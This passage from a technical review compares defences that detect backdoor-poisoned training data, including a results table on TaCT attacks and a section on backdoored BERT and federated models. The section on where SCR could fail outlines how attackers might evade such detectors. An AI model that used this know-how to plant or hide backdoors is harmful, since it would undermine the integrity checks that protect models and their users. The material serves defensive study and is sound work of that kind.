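Each pair of numbers gives the percentage of TaCT attack images found, followed by the percentage of clean images flagged. CIFAR-10 had 1,000 attack images, CIFAR-100 had 250 and Tiny ImageNet had 200.

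| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.8 / 5.9 | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 0.6 |
| Confusion training | 82.7 / 5.0 | 95.2 / 1.5 | 99.5 / 1.6 |
| AGPD | 95.2 / 0 | 0 / 0.1 | 98.0 / 36.0 |
| FLARE | 88.1 / 2.7 | 0 / 0.1 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Beatrix | 46.5 / 2.7 | 3.2 / 4.2 | 35.0 / 5.2 |

AGPD and FLARE worked well on CIFAR-10, but neither was reliable on the datasets with more classes and fewer attack images. AGPD found 98.0% of the attack images on Tiny ImageNet but also wrongly flagged about 36,000 clean images. Beatrix did poorly throughout. Its problem is not specific to TaCT, since it also found only 26.5% of the BadNets attack images on CIFAR-100. Beatrix did better on networks trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which Yang and colleagues describe as amplifying backdoor-related activations. With this training, its detection rate for TaCT rose to 91.0%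 on CIFAR-10 and 79.0% on Tiny ImageNet, but only to 17.6% on CIFAR-100.

SCR missed about two of the 1,000 attack images on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets. But it flagged about 2,900 clean images on CIFAR-10, although in theory its threshold should flag about 50 in a single infected class. On all three datasets, TaCT caused more false positives for SCR than any other attack.

Cover images may cause SCR's false alarms, as with SCAn's on GTSRB, because the cover classes also contain a group of images with the trigger. On Tiny ImageNet, SCR flagged about 560 clean images on average, more than the 500 normal images in the target class, so at least some came from other classes. Losing correctly labelled images that carry the trigger would do little harm, but it would be worse if SCR also discarded many ordinary images.

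Across all the attacks, retraining on the data that SCR kept reduced the average success rate to between 0.1% and 0.5%. Compared with removing exactly the poisoned images, overall accuracy differed by at most 0.3 percentage points, but accuracy on the target class was 2.3 to 3.6 points lower. SCR removed nothing from the unpoisoned datasets.

### Where SCR could fail

Yang and colleagues designed SCR for attacks with a single target class and leave attacks with several targets to future work. As with SCAn, each additional infected class makes the comparison between classes less sensitive. Since cover classes may also have strong shifts, an attacker might weaken SCR without adding targets by spreading cover images over many classes.

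SCR also depends on a shift that the attack images share. It found 98.6% to 99.8% of the attack images from Adap-Blend, which SCAn missed on all three datasets. The tests did not include Adap-Patch, whose several patches could move the representations in different directions. Triggers made from features of the target class, as in CASSOCK, might be even harder to detect, because a blend of clean images from that class could reproduce part of the trigger and remove it from the residual.

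Contaminated references would cause a similar problem. If the lighting example had an extra reference image at (0, 5) that carried the trigger, the best reconstruction of the attack image at (4, 5) would be (2, 3). The residual would shrink from (0, 5) to (2, 2), cutting the trigger's contribution by more than half. SCAn averages such an image with all the clean ones, whereas SCR can give it a large weight when it resembles the image under inspection.

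### Text, speech, malware and federated learning

Tang and colleagues expected SCAn to extend beyond images, but the experiments in other fields have used its successors. Beatrix's developers applied it to BERT, a language model, trained to recognise toxic comments. At a false positive rate of 5%, Beatrix caught 89.8% of comments whose trigger was look-alike characters and 75.2% of those whose trigger was an added sentence written by another language model. On a speech recogniser for ten commands, where the trigger was a 0.05-second burst of noise, it identified the infected class and caught 77.5% of the triggered recordings.

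Qi and colleagues tested confusion training on Ember, a set of 600,000 descriptions of Windows programs labelled as malicious or harmless. The method detected at least 99.8% of the poisoned items in two attacks, with false positive rates of 3%.

The results on comments and malware provide little evidence about TaCT, because both tasks have only two classes. If one is the target, the other must be the source, which leaves no third class to supply cover images.

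In federated learning, many devices, called clients, train a shared model without pooling their data, and some of them may be malicious. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, another version of the federated paper discussed above, proposes training a main model and a shadow model. The main model learns continually from all clients. The shadow model repeatedly starts from scratch and learns only from clients that a filter such as SPECTRE classifies as benign, and its training stops early to limit what it can learn from any attackers the filter misses. Here SPECTRE separates clients instead of images, and the method relies on SPECTRE's robust covariance estimate, not on variation shared between classes.
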